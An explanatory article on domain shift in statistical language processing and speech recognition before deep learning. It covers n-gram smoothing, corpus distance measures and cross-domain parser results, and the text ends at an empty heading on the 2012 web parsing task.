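# Domain shift failures in statistical language processing and speech recognition before deep learning

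## How statistical language systems learned from corpora

Domain shift is a difference between the material a speech or language system learned from and the material people use it on. A speech recognizer may learn from volunteers reading newspaper articles into a good microphone and then have to transcribe telephone calls. A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, may learn from financial journalism and then have to process e-mail or medical abstracts. A domain is a body of text or speech that shares topic, genre, style, speakers or recording conditions, but in practice it is usually a single corpus, a fixed collection of text or recordings. From the late 1980s to about 2012, before deep neural networks became dominant, most parsers, translation systems and speech recognizers learned from corpora, and they lost accuracy on material that differed from those corpora.

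Statistical systems came into use partly because earlier programs, which followed hand-written rules, failed abruptly on input that the rule-writers had not foreseen. Domain shift raises the question of whether statistics removed that weakness or replaced it with a dependence on the dataset.

### Hand-written rules and why they broke

A hand-written grammar consists of rules, such as "a sentence can be a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and a lexicon that lists the possible categories of each word. The parser searches for a combination of rules that covers the whole sentence. If the lexicon lacks one of the words, or the rules lack one of the constructions, no such combination exists and the parser returns no analysis. Researchers called such systems brittle because one small gap could prevent any output. Some builders reduced this problem by letting the program return partial analyses.

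Gaps in the rules were hard to close. Magerman (1994), in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, described how a linguist would usually read sentence after sentence and change the rules after each error. This could take years, and there was no reason to expect it to converge, because a change for a new sentence could undo the repair for an old one. Speech recognition had the same trouble. In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asked five groups for systems that could recognize a 1,000-word vocabulary in a restricted domain with less than 10% error. Carnegie Mellon's entry, HARPY, relied on a precomputed network of every sentence it might have to recognize. Magerman judged that this approach failed once the vocabulary and the domain grew.

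Adding rules caused a different problem, which *Statistical Methods and Linguistics* (Abney) illustrates with the sentence "John saw Mary". A grammar broad enough for real English also allows the sentence to be read as a noun phrase, about a Mary associated with a tool called a John saw. Ordinary sentences can have hundreds of such absurd parses. If the grammarian bans the constructions that produce them, the grammar starts to reject good English, such as "three pages of abstract".

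### What the advocates promised

Abney's solution was to put weights on the rules. The grammar can then stay permissive, because the program chooses the analysis with the best total weight over the absurd ones. Weights can also let a program analyse sentences with mistakes, such as "we sleeps", by applying a penalty for the wrong verb ending. Abney saw this as the way to move language processing beyond toy domains.

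Most of the evidence that weights should come from data rather than expert judgment came from speech. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora* (Church and Mercer, 1993) describes an IBM recognizer from the early 1970s that got 35% of test sentences right with penalties and bonuses its builders had tuned by hand. After the group estimated the same kinds of numbers from recordings, it got 82–83% right. The researchers then removed the pronunciation dictionary and had the system treat each word's spelling as its pronunciation, and even this version got 43% right. The result strongly supports training over guessing, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar input, because the original system's grammar was small enough to fit on a single sheet of paper.

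Church and Mercer described the wider aim as "broad (though possibly superficial) coverage of unrestricted text". Magerman added that a rule-based system had to be rebuilt almost from scratch for a new domain, while a statistical recognizer only needed retraining on text from that domain, read aloud. For advocates, robustness thus meant both that a system would return a usable answer for nearly any input and that people could move it to a new domain with little effort. Retraining, however, requires someone to collect new material and, for a parser, annotate it. Whether the old model would stay accurate on new material without retraining is a separate question.

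### The recognizer and its two models

The statistical recognizer rests on a single rule. Given the sound X, choose the word sequence W for which this product is largest:

P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words, and the second is the probability that someone would say those words. The rule follows from Bayes's theorem, since the probability of the sound is the same for every candidate W. Separate models estimate the two factors, usually from separate corpora.

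The acoustic model supplies P(X | W). Renals and Hain explain in *Speech Recognition* that the recognizer first turns the recording into a series of vectors, typically one of 39 numbers every 10 milliseconds, which describe the shape of the sound and how it is changing. A hidden Markov model (HMM) then treats each speech sound as a short chain of states, often three. Each state has a probability of passing to the next state and a distribution over the vectors it may produce. The states are called hidden because only the vectors can be observed. A pronunciation dictionary joins the sounds into words. Training uses recordings with word-for-word transcripts and adjusts the transition probabilities and distributions to make the recordings as probable as it can. The trained values therefore reflect the voices, rooms and microphones of the training corpus as well as the sounds of the language.

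For their experiments in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, Wegmann and Gillick (2010) trained a small recognizer on about 37,000 sentences of *Wall Street Journal* material, or 66 hours of speech by 284 people, all recorded with the same make of microphone. The recognizer got 18% of the words wrong when tested on about an hour of speech by 18 people from the same task. One of the two test sets excluded every sentence with a word outside the 5,000-word vocabulary, so it could not include errors caused by unknown words, which are common in real use.

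P(W) comes from a language model, nearly always an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the one or more words just before it. A bigram model uses one preceding word:

P(second word | first word) = count of the pair ÷ count of the first word

A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, using counts of word sequences. These counts need only text, so builders took them from large collections of writing. Renals and Hain note that spoken word sequences often have rather different statistics from written ones, so many recognizers started with a language model that did not match the speech they had to process.

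### How a count from the news misleads

Suppose someone reads out a shipping forecast containing the words "strong gales", and the recognizer's bigram counts come from news text. In the Associated Press counts that Church and Mercer print, "strong" comes directly before "economy" 102 times, "gains" 95 times and "sales" 67 times, all phrases typical of market reports. Suppose also, with invented figures, that "gales" never follows "strong" in the training text, and that the recorded sound is 20 times as probable if the word is "gales" as if it is "gains".

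With raw counts, the probability of "gales" after "strong" is zero. The product P(X | W) × P(W) is then zero too, so the system cannot choose the right answer, however clearly the speaker pronounces it. Smoothing, the standard remedy, moves a little probability from word pairs that occur in the training text to pairs that do not. Abney used the same point against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had argued that a statistical model cannot tell a new grammatical sentence from a new ungrammatical one, since both have a frequency of zero. Abney replied that a sentence with a count of zero can still have a probability above zero.

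The simplest kind of smoothing adds 1 to every count. "Strong gains" now has 96 and "strong gales" has 1, so the language model favours "gains" by 96 to 1. The sound favours "gales" by 20 to 1, so "gains" still wins by almost 5 to 1. If the counts had come from old shipping forecasts, with 40 cases of "strong gales" and none of "strong gains", the recognizer would have produced the right words from the same sound. Practical recognizers also raise P(W) to a power to balance it against the acoustic score, and a power above 1 gives the counts even more influence.

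Better smoothing methods estimate rare cases more carefully, and some fall back on how common "gales" is by itself, but that frequency comes from the same news text. Smoothing makes the right answer possible but cannot correct the preference for the wrong one, because the training counts contain no evidence against it.

### Taggers, parsers and translators

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. A statistical tagger chooses the tag sequence with the highest product of two kinds of probability: that of each word given its tag, and that of each tag given the two tags before it. It estimates both from a corpus in which every word already has a correct tag. In the sentence "I see a bird", the first kind is almost enough to determine the tags. Church and Mercer report that "see" is a verb in 771 of its 772 occurrences in the Brown Corpus, and "bird" is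 a noun in all 25. The remaining use of "see" would be the noun in "the Holy See", which would be much more common in a history of the papacy. Church and Mercer nevertheless wrote that most such taggers got at least 95% of words right "with practically no restrictions on the input text".

Francis and Kucera compiled the Brown Corpus to cover a broad range of American prose. According to their *Manual of Information* (1964), it holds 1,014,312 words printed in 1961, in 500 samples of about 2,000 words each. The samples fall into 15 categories that run from newspaper reports to science fiction and romance, but only four of the 500 samples are financial reporting. The compilers left out verse, drama and any fiction that was more than half dialogue, so even this mixed corpus represents only edited writing.

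Parsers needed a treebank, a more expensive kind of corpus in which annotators have marked the full structure of each sentence. The simplest treebank parser is a probabilistic context-free grammar, which takes its rules from the annotated trees. The probability of a rule is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of times its left-hand category occurs, and the probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. Such a grammar is seriously limited because it does not account for particular words. In Magerman's example, "Print the file in the buffer" and "Print the file on the printer" have the same sequence of categories, but "in the buffer" describes the file while "on the printer" specifies where to print. Later parsers therefore estimated probabilities for individual words and pairs of words, which improved accuracy but also tied the parsers more closely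 to the vocabulary of their treebanks.

Magerman's parser learned from some 28,000 sentences of IBM computer manuals. He compared it with a parser whose grammar an experienced linguist had spent most of a decade perfecting. On sentences of up to 25 words, 78% of the learned parser's analyses had no phrase boundary that conflicted with the treebank, compared with 69% for the linguist's. Fewer than two in five of the learned parser's trees matched the treebank exactly. Both parsers were developed on the same manuals and tested on sentences from the same domain, so the choice of domain favored neither, and the nine-point lead doesn't show how they would perform on other kinds of text.

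The Penn Treebank became the standard resource for English. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, in *The Penn Treebank*, report that between 1989 and 1996 the project produced about 7 million words with part-of-speech tags, 3 million with simple phrase structure, and over 2 million in a richer scheme that also marks who did what to whom. Programs made a first analysis and annotators corrected it by hand. The collection includes computer manuals, nursing notes and telephone conversations, but parser researchers settled on its *Wall Street Journal* (WSJ) text, more from habit than from a lack of other data. By convention, they trained on roughly 40,000 WSJ sentences and tested on about 2,400 others from the same newspaper.

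Statistical translation applied the recognizer's rule to two languages. To translate a French sentence F, the system chooses the English sentence E with the largest P(E) × P(F | E). An n-gram model of English supplies P(E). P(F | E) is estimated from parallel text, which has the same content in both languages, such as the Canadian Hansards, the English and French record of parliamentary debates. The first IBM systems estimated how individual words translate. Phrase-based translation, the dominant method of the 2000s, counted how often short French word sequences lined up with English ones. It then covered a new sentence with sequences from the resulting table and scored the possible combinations and orders. Church and Mercer warned that such sources have quirks, noting that the Hansards are full of phrases like "honour and duty to present" and "Hear! Hear!". Systems had no translation for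 a word that never occurred in the parallel text, and commonly copied it into the output unchanged.

### Measures of success

Each task had its own score.

| Measure | Used for | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | Speech recognition | Wrong, missing and inserted words, added up, as a percentage of the words actually spoken |
| F1 | Parsers and name recognizers | 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision P is the share of the system's phrases or names that are correct, and recall R is the share of the correct ones that it found |
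| Labelled attachment score (LAS) | Parsers that link each word to its grammatical head | Percentage of words with both the right head and the right relation to it |
| Perplexity | Language models | 2 to the power H, where H is the average of −log₂ P(word given the words before it) over the test text; lower is better |
| BLEU | Translation | Geometric mean of the shares of one- to four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a human translation, multiplied by a penalty for output that is too short |

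WER can exceed 100%, because a recognizer can insert any number of extra words. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose from, can improve while recognition gets worse. Magerman gave an extreme example with yes-or-no choices. A model that always gives the right option a probability of 0.51 is always right, and its cross-entropy H is about 0.97 bits. Another model gives the right option a probability of 1 half of the time and 0.49 otherwise, so it is right only half of the time, yet its H is lower, at about 0.51 bits.

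Each score is an average over one test set. A worse score on a second test set does not prove domain shift, because the new material may be harder for any system. A cleaner comparison is between the original system and one trained on the second domain, both tested on the second test set.

### One distribution for training and testing

These methods assume that the training examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Under this assumption, the error on a fresh sample from that distribution is a fair estimate of the error in use, and more training data bring the model's probabilities closer to the true ones. The estimate may be wrong when people use the system on material from another distribution.

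Language does not fit the assumption well even within one corpus. Church and Mercer cut the Brown Corpus into ten equal parts and counted the word "Kennedy" in each: 58, 57, 2, 12, 6, 1, 4, 0, 0, 0. If the word were equally likely to appear anywhere, the variance of these counts would be about 14, but it is 539. The corpus begins with newspapers and ends with fiction, which probably accounts for much of the pattern. A model trained only on the first part would have predicted dozens of occurrences in the last.

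Researchers routinely tested models on held-out data, sentences not used in training, because a model can score well on its training sentences by memorizing them. But the held-out sentences normally came from the same corpus. When Church and Mercer explained how to measure a language model, they used one sample of *Wall Street Journal* text to fit the model and another to test it. Two such samples share a house style, a vocabulary and a period's news, and two sets of recordings from one project may share the microphone and the room. These shared features raise the test score of a model that relies on them, so the score does not show how well the model would perform where they are absent.

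Magerman identified part of the problem in 1994 and acknowledged that two of his own earlier papers shared it. He wrote that splitting a corpus at random makes the test data as statistically similar to the training data as possible. He also trained on the first 90% of his training corpus and tested on the final 10%, and accuracy was significantly higher than on a test set that was not adjacent to the training text. Both tests used computer manuals. If closeness within one domain could raise accuracy, published results on held-out data probably overstated performance even more for users with a different kind of text.

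Researchers had to depart from the standard design to measure the loss. Some trained on one corpus and tested on another. Speech researchers changed the microphone, the noise or the speaking style while keeping other things fixed, or generated artificial speech that obeyed the HMM's assumptions. Theorists derived limits on the error that a change of distribution can cause, and the organizers of shared contests gave teams a source domain and a target domain. There are also reports from systems in daily use. Most of this work shows how much accuracy learned systems lost, and some of it shows why. Far fewer researchers measured how much a hand-written system lost on the same unfamiliar material, which one needs to know to decide whether learned systems were any less brittle than the rules they replaced.

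## What counts as a domain

A parser trained on the *Wall Street Journal* may lose accuracy on e-mail because e-mail has different subjects, a less formal tone, different kinds of sentences and often different annotators. The word "domain" covers all of these differences, although linguists had separate names for several of them.

### Genre, register, style and topic

In *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, Lee (2001) gave a genre label to each of the 4,124 files in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech. Lee first defined a genre as a category of texts that a culture recognizes, such as the will or the affidavit, and that people identify by purpose and audience rather than by wording. A register is the language that goes with a kind of situation, so wills and affidavits are two genres that share a legal register. Style is how an individual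 writes or speaks, especially how formally. Topic is what a text is about. Lee quotes EAGLES, a European standards group, which judged existing topic classifications unreliable because each corpus project had its own. In the scheme Lee recommends, "domain" means only the broad field a text belongs to, such as science, religion or government.

Register can change within a genre. Lee notes that some kinds of official document in English have become more conversational and personal while keeping the same genre label. A system trained on the older documents could therefore encounter a domain shift within one genre.

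### Biber's dimensions

In a 1988 book, the linguist Douglas Biber set out multidimensional analysis, a method that uses counts of grammatical features to find out how texts differ. *Comparing Corpora* (Kilgarriff, 2001) summarizes the method. The researcher collects samples of many kinds of speech and writing and counts features that are likely to tell them apart, such as contractions, prepositions and present-tense verbs. Factor analysis then reduces these counts to a few underlying variables, called factors, that account for much of how the features rise and fall together across the samples. Each feature has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the feature follows that factor. Features with large positive loadings tend to occur in the same texts, and features with large negative loadings tend to be common where the first group is rare. The researcher then names the factor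 as a dimension, based on what the features in each group have in common.

A text's score on a dimension is

sum of z for the positive features − sum of z for the negative features

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the text's rate for a feature lies above or below the average.

Biber found seven dimensions for English. The most important, "Involved versus Informational Production", separates conversation from academic prose and official documents, and news reporting falls towards the informational end. Features of involved language include contractions, second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, verbs of thought such as "believe", and clauses that omit "that". Informational language has more nouns, prepositions and long words, and a more varied vocabulary. "I don't think you're ready" has two contractions, a verb of thought, an omitted "that" and a second-person pronoun,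 with no noun or preposition. "The company reported a decline in earnings" has three nouns and a preposition, and none of the involved features. A parser trained on sentences like the second has few examples of the constructions in the first.

The procedure finds which features occur together, but naming the dimensions requires assuming that these features share a communicative function, as Biber acknowledges in the chapter *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (online edition, 2012). Lee doubted whether the dimensions were statistically valid or would stay stable. Lee also questioned the usefulness of the text types Biber later derived from them, which classed 29% of official documents as "scientific exposition".

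### The mixture inside one newspaper

Even the Penn Treebank, the standard source domain for English parsers, contains several genres. Webber (2009), in *Genre distinctions for discourse in the Penn TreeBank*, sorted its articles into four. According to a Carnegie Mellon seminar's *Pre-Meeting Summary 4/21* (2011), Webber found that the genres differ in the senses of their discourse connectives, words such as "since" that link statements and can have more than one sense. The genres also differ in the relations that readers have to infer because no connective marks them. Palmer and Friedrich, in *Genre distinctions and discourse modes*, used some of the same texts and found that genres also differ in their mix of events, states and general statements.

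"Trained on WSJ" therefore describes the source of the text better than the language in it. A program that learned the usual sense of "since" from the whole newspaper would be averaging over its genres, and could do worse on one of them even when tested on text from the same corpus. Webber's comparison does not measure whether parsers made more errors on some genres than on others.

### Measuring the distance between corpora

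Kilgarriff wanted one number for how far apart two corpora are, partly so that developers could estimate the cost of moving a language system to new material. The method takes the most common words, 500 in the main experiments, and works out how often each would occur in each corpus if both used it at the same rate. The distance is

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

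over all the words and both corpora.

Jensen-Shannon divergence, another common measure, compares the word probabilities of the two corpora, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The simplest measure of the difference between two corpora is the out-of-vocabulary rate, here the percentage of words in the test text that never occur in the training text. Another measure compares word probabilities and runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when the corpora have no word in common.

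Suppose that a news corpus and an e-mail corpus have 100 words each and use only four different words.

| Word | Count in news | Count in e-mail | Expected in each | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| said | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| shares | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| you | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The χ² distance is 70. For the divergence, the news half of the formula gives 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.38. The e-mail half gives 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or 0.30. The average of the two is about 0.34. The out-of-vocabulary rate is 40% for a system trained on the news and tested on the e-mail, because "you" doesn't appear in the news, and 20% in the other direction.

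χ², the divergence and the out-of-vocabulary rate can rank corpora differently by closeness. If both corpora were twice as long with the same proportions, χ² would double and the other two would not change. The difference in how often "said" appears adds to χ² and the divergence but does not affect the out-of-vocabulary rate. Because all three measures use counts of single words, none detects a change in word order.

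To test χ², Kilgarriff built sets of corpora whose order of similarity was known in advance. The first corpus in a set held text from one source only, the second had 10% from another source, the third 20%, and so on. A good measure should put the first corpus closer to the second than to the third. χ² did better than a comparison of word ranks on 13 of 21 such sets and worse on five. Both did better than trigram language models on the four sets where Kilgarriff tried all the measures. With mixtures of *Accountancy* magazine and *The Guardian*, for example, χ² gave the right answer 91% of the time and the trigram models 80–82%. The test shows that word counts can be used to detect how much of a corpus comes from a second source, which is easier than predicting how a parser will perform.

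Kilgarriff also measured how much each corpus varied internally, by comparing random halves of it. On a version of χ² adjusted for the number of words compared, *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, two British broadsheets, were 4.1 apart, about the same as two halves of either paper. *The Guardian* and the record of the British Parliament were 22.6 apart. But one publication can vary more internally than two others differ from each other. Two halves of the *British Medical Journal* were 8.1 apart, while *New Musical Express*, a pop magazine, and *The Face*, a fashion magazine, were only 5.8 apart.

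Statistical significance does not show which differences matter, because words cluster, as "Kennedy" does in the Brown Corpus, and almost any two large collections therefore differ significantly. Kilgarriff divided 820 long written texts from the BNC at random into two groups. If words occurred independently, each would contribute about 0.5 to the test statistic on average, but the ten most common words averaged 18.8.

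A large difference between two corpora does not necessarily cause errors. When Kilgarriff compared British with American writing, spelling pairs such as "colour" and "color" were among the most extreme differences, yet a list of variant spellings would remove them without changing a parser's grammar. Counts can show that two corpora differ in some feature, but finding out whether that feature reduces accuracy requires running a system on both, ideally on texts that differ only in that feature.

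### Predicting accuracy from distance

Kilgarriff warned that a measure might accurately predict the cost of moving one system but not another, and that its predictions could only be checked against the actual costs. Plank (2016) ran a small test of this kind in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*. She trained TnT, a tagger based on a hidden Markov model, on WSJ text and ran it on ten test sets, seven of them in English.

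| Test material | Out-of-vocabulary rate (%) | Words tagged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 20 | 96.6 |
| Reviews by people under 35 | 20 | 86.1 |
| Reviews by people over 45 | 22 | 86.7 |
| Web answers | 27 | 90.1 |
| Twitter, first sample | 28 | 90.3 |
| E-mail | 29 | 91.0 |
| Twitter, second sample | 52 | 66.0 |

The other three sets were Danish, Portuguese and Swedish, on which an English tagger could hardly succeed. Over all ten sets, accuracy fell as the out-of-vocabulary rate rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Without the foreign languages and the second Twitter sample, the correlation was 0.23 and not statistically significant, though the remaining six sets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The rate is still a poor guide on its own, because reviews by younger people had the same rate as the WSJ test set, but accuracy on them was more than ten points lower. Plank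 also compared how often each pair of tags occurred in sequence and found that the younger reviewers' tag sequences were harder to predict. Annotators may also have tagged the reviews by somewhat different conventions, which would lower accuracy even if the language were the same.

The result also holds for a newer, neural tagger. The one Plank ran on the same sets was somewhat more accurate overall than TnT, but the two taggers' scores had a correlation of 0.95.

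Similarity can still help developers choose training data, because they only have to rank the available texts, not predict the size of a loss. In *Effective Measures of Domain Similarity for Parsing*, Plank and van Noord (2011) evaluated automatic ways to find suitable training data for a given test text. They started from earlier evidence that parsers benefit most from data that match the target, and observed that most adaptation work had assumed that domains "are somehow given".

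### Label, bundle or region

When researchers define a domain as a particular named corpus, others can get the same texts and repeat the test, but corpora differ from one another in several ways at once, and each difference may have a separate effect.

van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a Domain?*, tried to separate two of them, topic and genre. They collected Arabic news articles and readers' comments on the same articles, so that both genres covered the same five topics in similar amounts. They then trained a phrase-based translation system on about equal quantities of each genre. The system scored 19.9 BLEU on news and 16.0 on comments, a gap of 3.9 points. Topics differed by only 0.6 points on average, and the researchers concluded that genre matters far more.

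In their detailed scores, however, the effect of a topic depended on the genre, so a single figure for each can mislead. Politics was the easiest topic in the news, at 21.3, and the hardest in the comments, at 13.6, so its average hides two large and opposite effects. In the comments, politics scored 4.1 points below health, slightly more than the overall gap between genres. One likely reason is that political comments often used Egyptian dialect forms that the system did not cover.

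Part of the gap between news and comments must reflect how varied comments are, not just domain shift, because the training data contained as many comments as news. The system had the right translation for 73.8% of one-word phrases in the news but only 56.2% in the comments. A bilingual speaker examined the unknown words and found that 78% of those in the news were rare but correct words, such as names, while 43% of those in the comments were spelling errors.

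Plank went further and proposed treating a domain as a region in a "variety space", whose dimensions include language, topic, genre and the writer's age and personality. A dataset is then a sample

D ~ P(X, Y | V)

where X is the text, Y is its annotation and V stands for all the factors that shaped them. The two Twitter samples support the idea. They come from the same medium, but the tagger was 24 points more accurate on one than on the other, so "Twitter" is a poor name for a single domain. The drawback is that, as Plank admits, nobody knows how many factors V contains or what they all are. The proposal warns against trusting labels, but it supplies no way to calculate how far a new text lies from the training data.

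Researchers working on neural systems continued to use "domain" loosely, and some continued to object. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020), a survey, reported that the word still usually meant a type of corpus fixed by the dataset, and recommended "variety" instead. *Variation is the Norm* (2026) objects to treating departures from a standard language as noise. Dialect and informal spelling carry information about who is speaking, and some languages have no standard form. On this view, e-mail or dialect is "out of domain" only because of the researchers' choice of training corpus, whether or not the text itself is unusual.

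A claim that a system "fails out of domain" therefore needs to name both corpora and state how they differ. The kind of difference also matters when comparing learned systems with hand-written rules. A misspelled or unknown word can be missing from a hand-written lexicon as easily as from a learned one. But a grammarian can write a rule for imperatives without having seen many, whereas a parser trained on newswire has few examples for estimating how likely they are. Plank cites a finding that imperatives are about a hundred times as common in a treebank of web text as in newswire.

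## Parsers and taggers tested outside newswire

The most direct way to measure domain shift is to train a parser on one corpus and run it on another. Researchers did this between 1997 and 2012, first on the genres of the Brown Corpus and later on biomedical abstracts and web text. Accuracy nearly always fell. Some tests also included a parser trained on the target domain for comparison.

### Parsing across the genres of one corpus

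Sekine (1997), in *The Domain Dependence of Parsing*, treated each of the Brown Corpus's 15 categories as a domain and counted how often each grammar rule occurred in it. In press reports, the most frequent rule formed a prepositional phrase from a preposition and a noun phrase, and it accounted for 8.4% of all rule uses. In romance fiction, the most frequent rule formed a noun phrase from a single pronoun, and it accounted for 9.5%. Sekine also listed rules at least five times as common in one domain as in the whole corpus. These covered noun phrases like "First Lady Jacqueline Kennedy" in press reports, "To the editor:" in editorials, and references such as "St. Peter 1:4" in religious writing.

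For the parsing test, Sekine chose four non-fiction and four fiction domains and trained each grammar on about 48,000 words. A general dictionary supplied words missing from the training text, to keep unknown words from affecting the results. The F1 scores below combine Sekine's recall and precision figures.

| Source of the training text | F1 on press reports | F1 on romance fiction |
|---|---|---|
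| Same domain | 65.4 | 66.0 |
| Same class (non-fiction or fiction) | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| All eight domains | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| The other class | 60.7 | 62.0 |

The grammar from the other class scored four to five points below the grammar from the same domain. Vocabulary and corpus size were largely controlled, so most of that loss probably came from differences in sentence structure. The grammar drawn from all eight domains was not the best on any of them. In three closely related kinds of fiction, however, a general fiction grammar did better than the grammar from the specific domain. Sekine argued that a small sample of one domain covers too few constructions, and that similar domains can supply the missing ones.

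Sekine then varied the amount of training text. A parser trained on 92 samples of mixed non-fiction parsed press reports about as accurately as one trained on 24 samples of press reports. About a quarter of the mixed samples were press reports, so the rest contributed almost nothing. Sekine concluded that developers should prepare a separate grammar for each domain, contrary to the hope of building one parser for all text.

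### From the newspaper to fiction

In *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, Gildea (2001) used a more accurate parser and the standard WSJ training set. The other corpus was the fully parsed part of Brown in the Penn Treebank, about 25,000 sentences, mostly from fiction. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) lists Gildea's scores for sentences of up to 40 words.

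| Training text | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WSJ | WSJ | 86.4 |
| WSJ | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| WSJ and Brown | Brown | 84.3 |

The WSJ-trained parser scored 5.8 points lower on Brown than on WSJ. Training on Brown recovered 3.4 points, even though the Brown training set had only a little over half as many sentences. The mismatch between the corpora therefore accounts for at least about 3.4 points of the drop. The other 2.4 could be due to the smaller training set or to Brown being harder to parse.

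Adding all 40,000 WSJ sentences to the Brown training set raised the score by only 0.3 points, and Gildea concluded that even a large amount of text from another domain was of little use to a parser of this kind. Roark and Bacchiani (2003), in *Supervised and unsupervised PCFG adaptation to novel domains*, found that the gain was small partly because Gildea had added the counts from the two corpora without weighting them. When they chose the weights by testing on held-out Brown text, the WSJ sentences added nearly a full point.

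They also tested the opposite direction, where the parser did much worse. When trained on Brown and tested on WSJ, it had an F1 of about 77, ten points below the same parser trained on WSJ. On Brown text, the WSJ-trained parser had been less than four points behind the Brown-trained one. The smaller size of the Brown training set cannot be the main reason for the larger gap, because a parser trained on 2,000 WSJ sentences did better on WSJ than one trained on nearly 20,000 Brown sentences.

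### What the word pairs contributed

Statistics on pairs of words, such as how likely "stocks" is to be the subject of "rose", make a parser depend on the vocabulary of its treebank, so Gildea removed them and repeated the tests. *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (Klein and Manning, 2003) reports that accuracy fell by at most 0.5% on text from the same domain and not at all on text from a different one.

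Klein and Manning thought the treebank was too small to provide useful word pairs. Even in financial news, "stocks stabilized" occurs only once in the treebank's million words, and "stocks skyrocketed" never does. *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model* (Bikel, 2004) showed that this was only part of the explanation. Bikel had earlier found that a similar parser, when it looked for a word-pair statistic, found one only 1.49% of the time, but that count included the many poor analyses that a parser considers and drops. For the analyses that the parser finally chose, the figure was 28.8%. So the parser often had word-pair statistics, but they were nearly the same as the more general statistics it would otherwise have used. Knowing the head word of a phrase added, on average, only about 0.11 bits of information about the word that modified the head.

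Bikel's analysis used WSJ text, so it explains why word pairs mattered so little there. Gildea's result shows that word pairs learned from the WSJ did not help at all on Brown. They did not cause the loss either, since removing them did not raise the score. The part of the loss that came from the mismatch must lie mainly in the parser's remaining statistics, on single words and grammatical structure.

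### Reranking and self-training

By 2006 parsers had become more accurate, but they still scored lower outside newswire. McClosky and colleagues started with a parser that scored 89.7 on WSJ and 82.9 on Brown, and tried to improve the Brown score without using annotated Brown text.

Their first technique was reranking. The parser lists its 50 most probable analyses of a sentence, and a second model, which can use far more detail, chooses among them. This raised the Brown score to 85.2. The reranker had over a million features, all learned from WSJ, but a reranker trained on Brown also scored 85.2 with the same parser. Apparently, many of the parser's typical mistakes were the same in fiction as in financial news.

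The second technique, self-training, uses the parser's own output as additional training data:

1. Train the parser and the reranker on the annotated WSJ sentences.
2. Run the parser on 2.5 million unannotated sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*, keeping 50 analyses of each.
3. Use the reranker to pick the best analysis of each sentence.
4. Add these analyses to the WSJ treebank and retrain the parser on everything.
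5. Parse the Brown test sentences with the new parser and the original reranker.

The Brown score rose to 87.8, compared with 88.4 for a parser and reranker trained on annotated Brown text. Without a reranker at test time, the self-trained parser scored higher, 87.1 to 86.7.

A parser can learn from its own guesses partly because the reranker corrects some of them. McClosky and colleagues also suggested that the new sentences filled gaps left by the small WSJ treebank. These sentences came from the *Los Angeles Times*, not from fiction, so the improvement implies that part of the original loss came from having too few examples of kinds that more journalism could supply. But the self-trained parser had learned from more than a hundred times as many sentences as the Brown-trained one. When the researchers added 250,000 of the newspaper sentences to the Brown-trained parser's training data,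 its score on a development set rose from 87.4 to 88.1, compared with 87.7 for the self-trained parser.

Self-training was also unpredictable. Adding automatically parsed sentences from Brown itself improved the parser when used alone, but lowered the score of the parser and reranker together from 86.6 to 86.1. The researchers could not explain this.

The gains were smaller on text less like newspaper writing. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the WSJ-trained parser scored 74.0. Reranking raised the score to 75.9, and adding self-training raised it to 77.0. McClosky and colleagues acknowledged that Brown is relatively close to WSJ and left larger domain differences for future work.

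### Biomedical text and questions

Biologists wanted parsers that could help extract facts from research papers, whose vocabulary is very different from a newspaper's. In *Parsing Biomedical Literature*, Lease and Charniak (2005) worked with GENIA, an annotated corpus of biomedical abstracts. They found that the Penn Treebank's vocabulary was too limited for scientific and technical writing and that this significantly reduced accuracy. By adding part-of-speech tags, dictionary phrases and lists of names from existing biomedical resources, they reduced the parser's errors by 14.2% without using any parsed sentences from the new domain.

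*Evaluating and Integrating Treebank Parsers on a Biomedical Corpus* (Clegg and Shepherd, 2005) compared three leading parsers on molecular biology text and on an extract from the Penn Treebank. Combining the parsers, for example by voting, improved results on the biology text.

Questions typed into a search system create a different kind of mismatch. Their words may be ordinary, but newspapers print few questions, so the parser's training data contains few examples of how they are built. Rimell and Clark (2008), in *Adapting a Lexicalized-Grammar Parser to Contrasting Domains*, adapted one parser to both biomedical text and questions. Their parser gives every word a part-of-speech tag and then a more detailed category that specifies what the word can combine with. A transitive verb, for instance, needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. Rimell and Clark annotated new text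 only with tags and categories, which is much less work than drawing full trees.

According to Plank's 2011 doctoral thesis, quoted in Fandom's *Domain adaptation of syntactic parsers*, more of the improvement on biomedical text came from retraining the part-of-speech tagger, while retraining the component that assigns the detailed categories helped more on questions. Rimell and Clark concluded that biomedical text differs from news mainly in vocabulary, and questions mainly in syntax. A longer word list would therefore help a lot with biomedical text but only a little with questions.

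### The 2012 web parsing task

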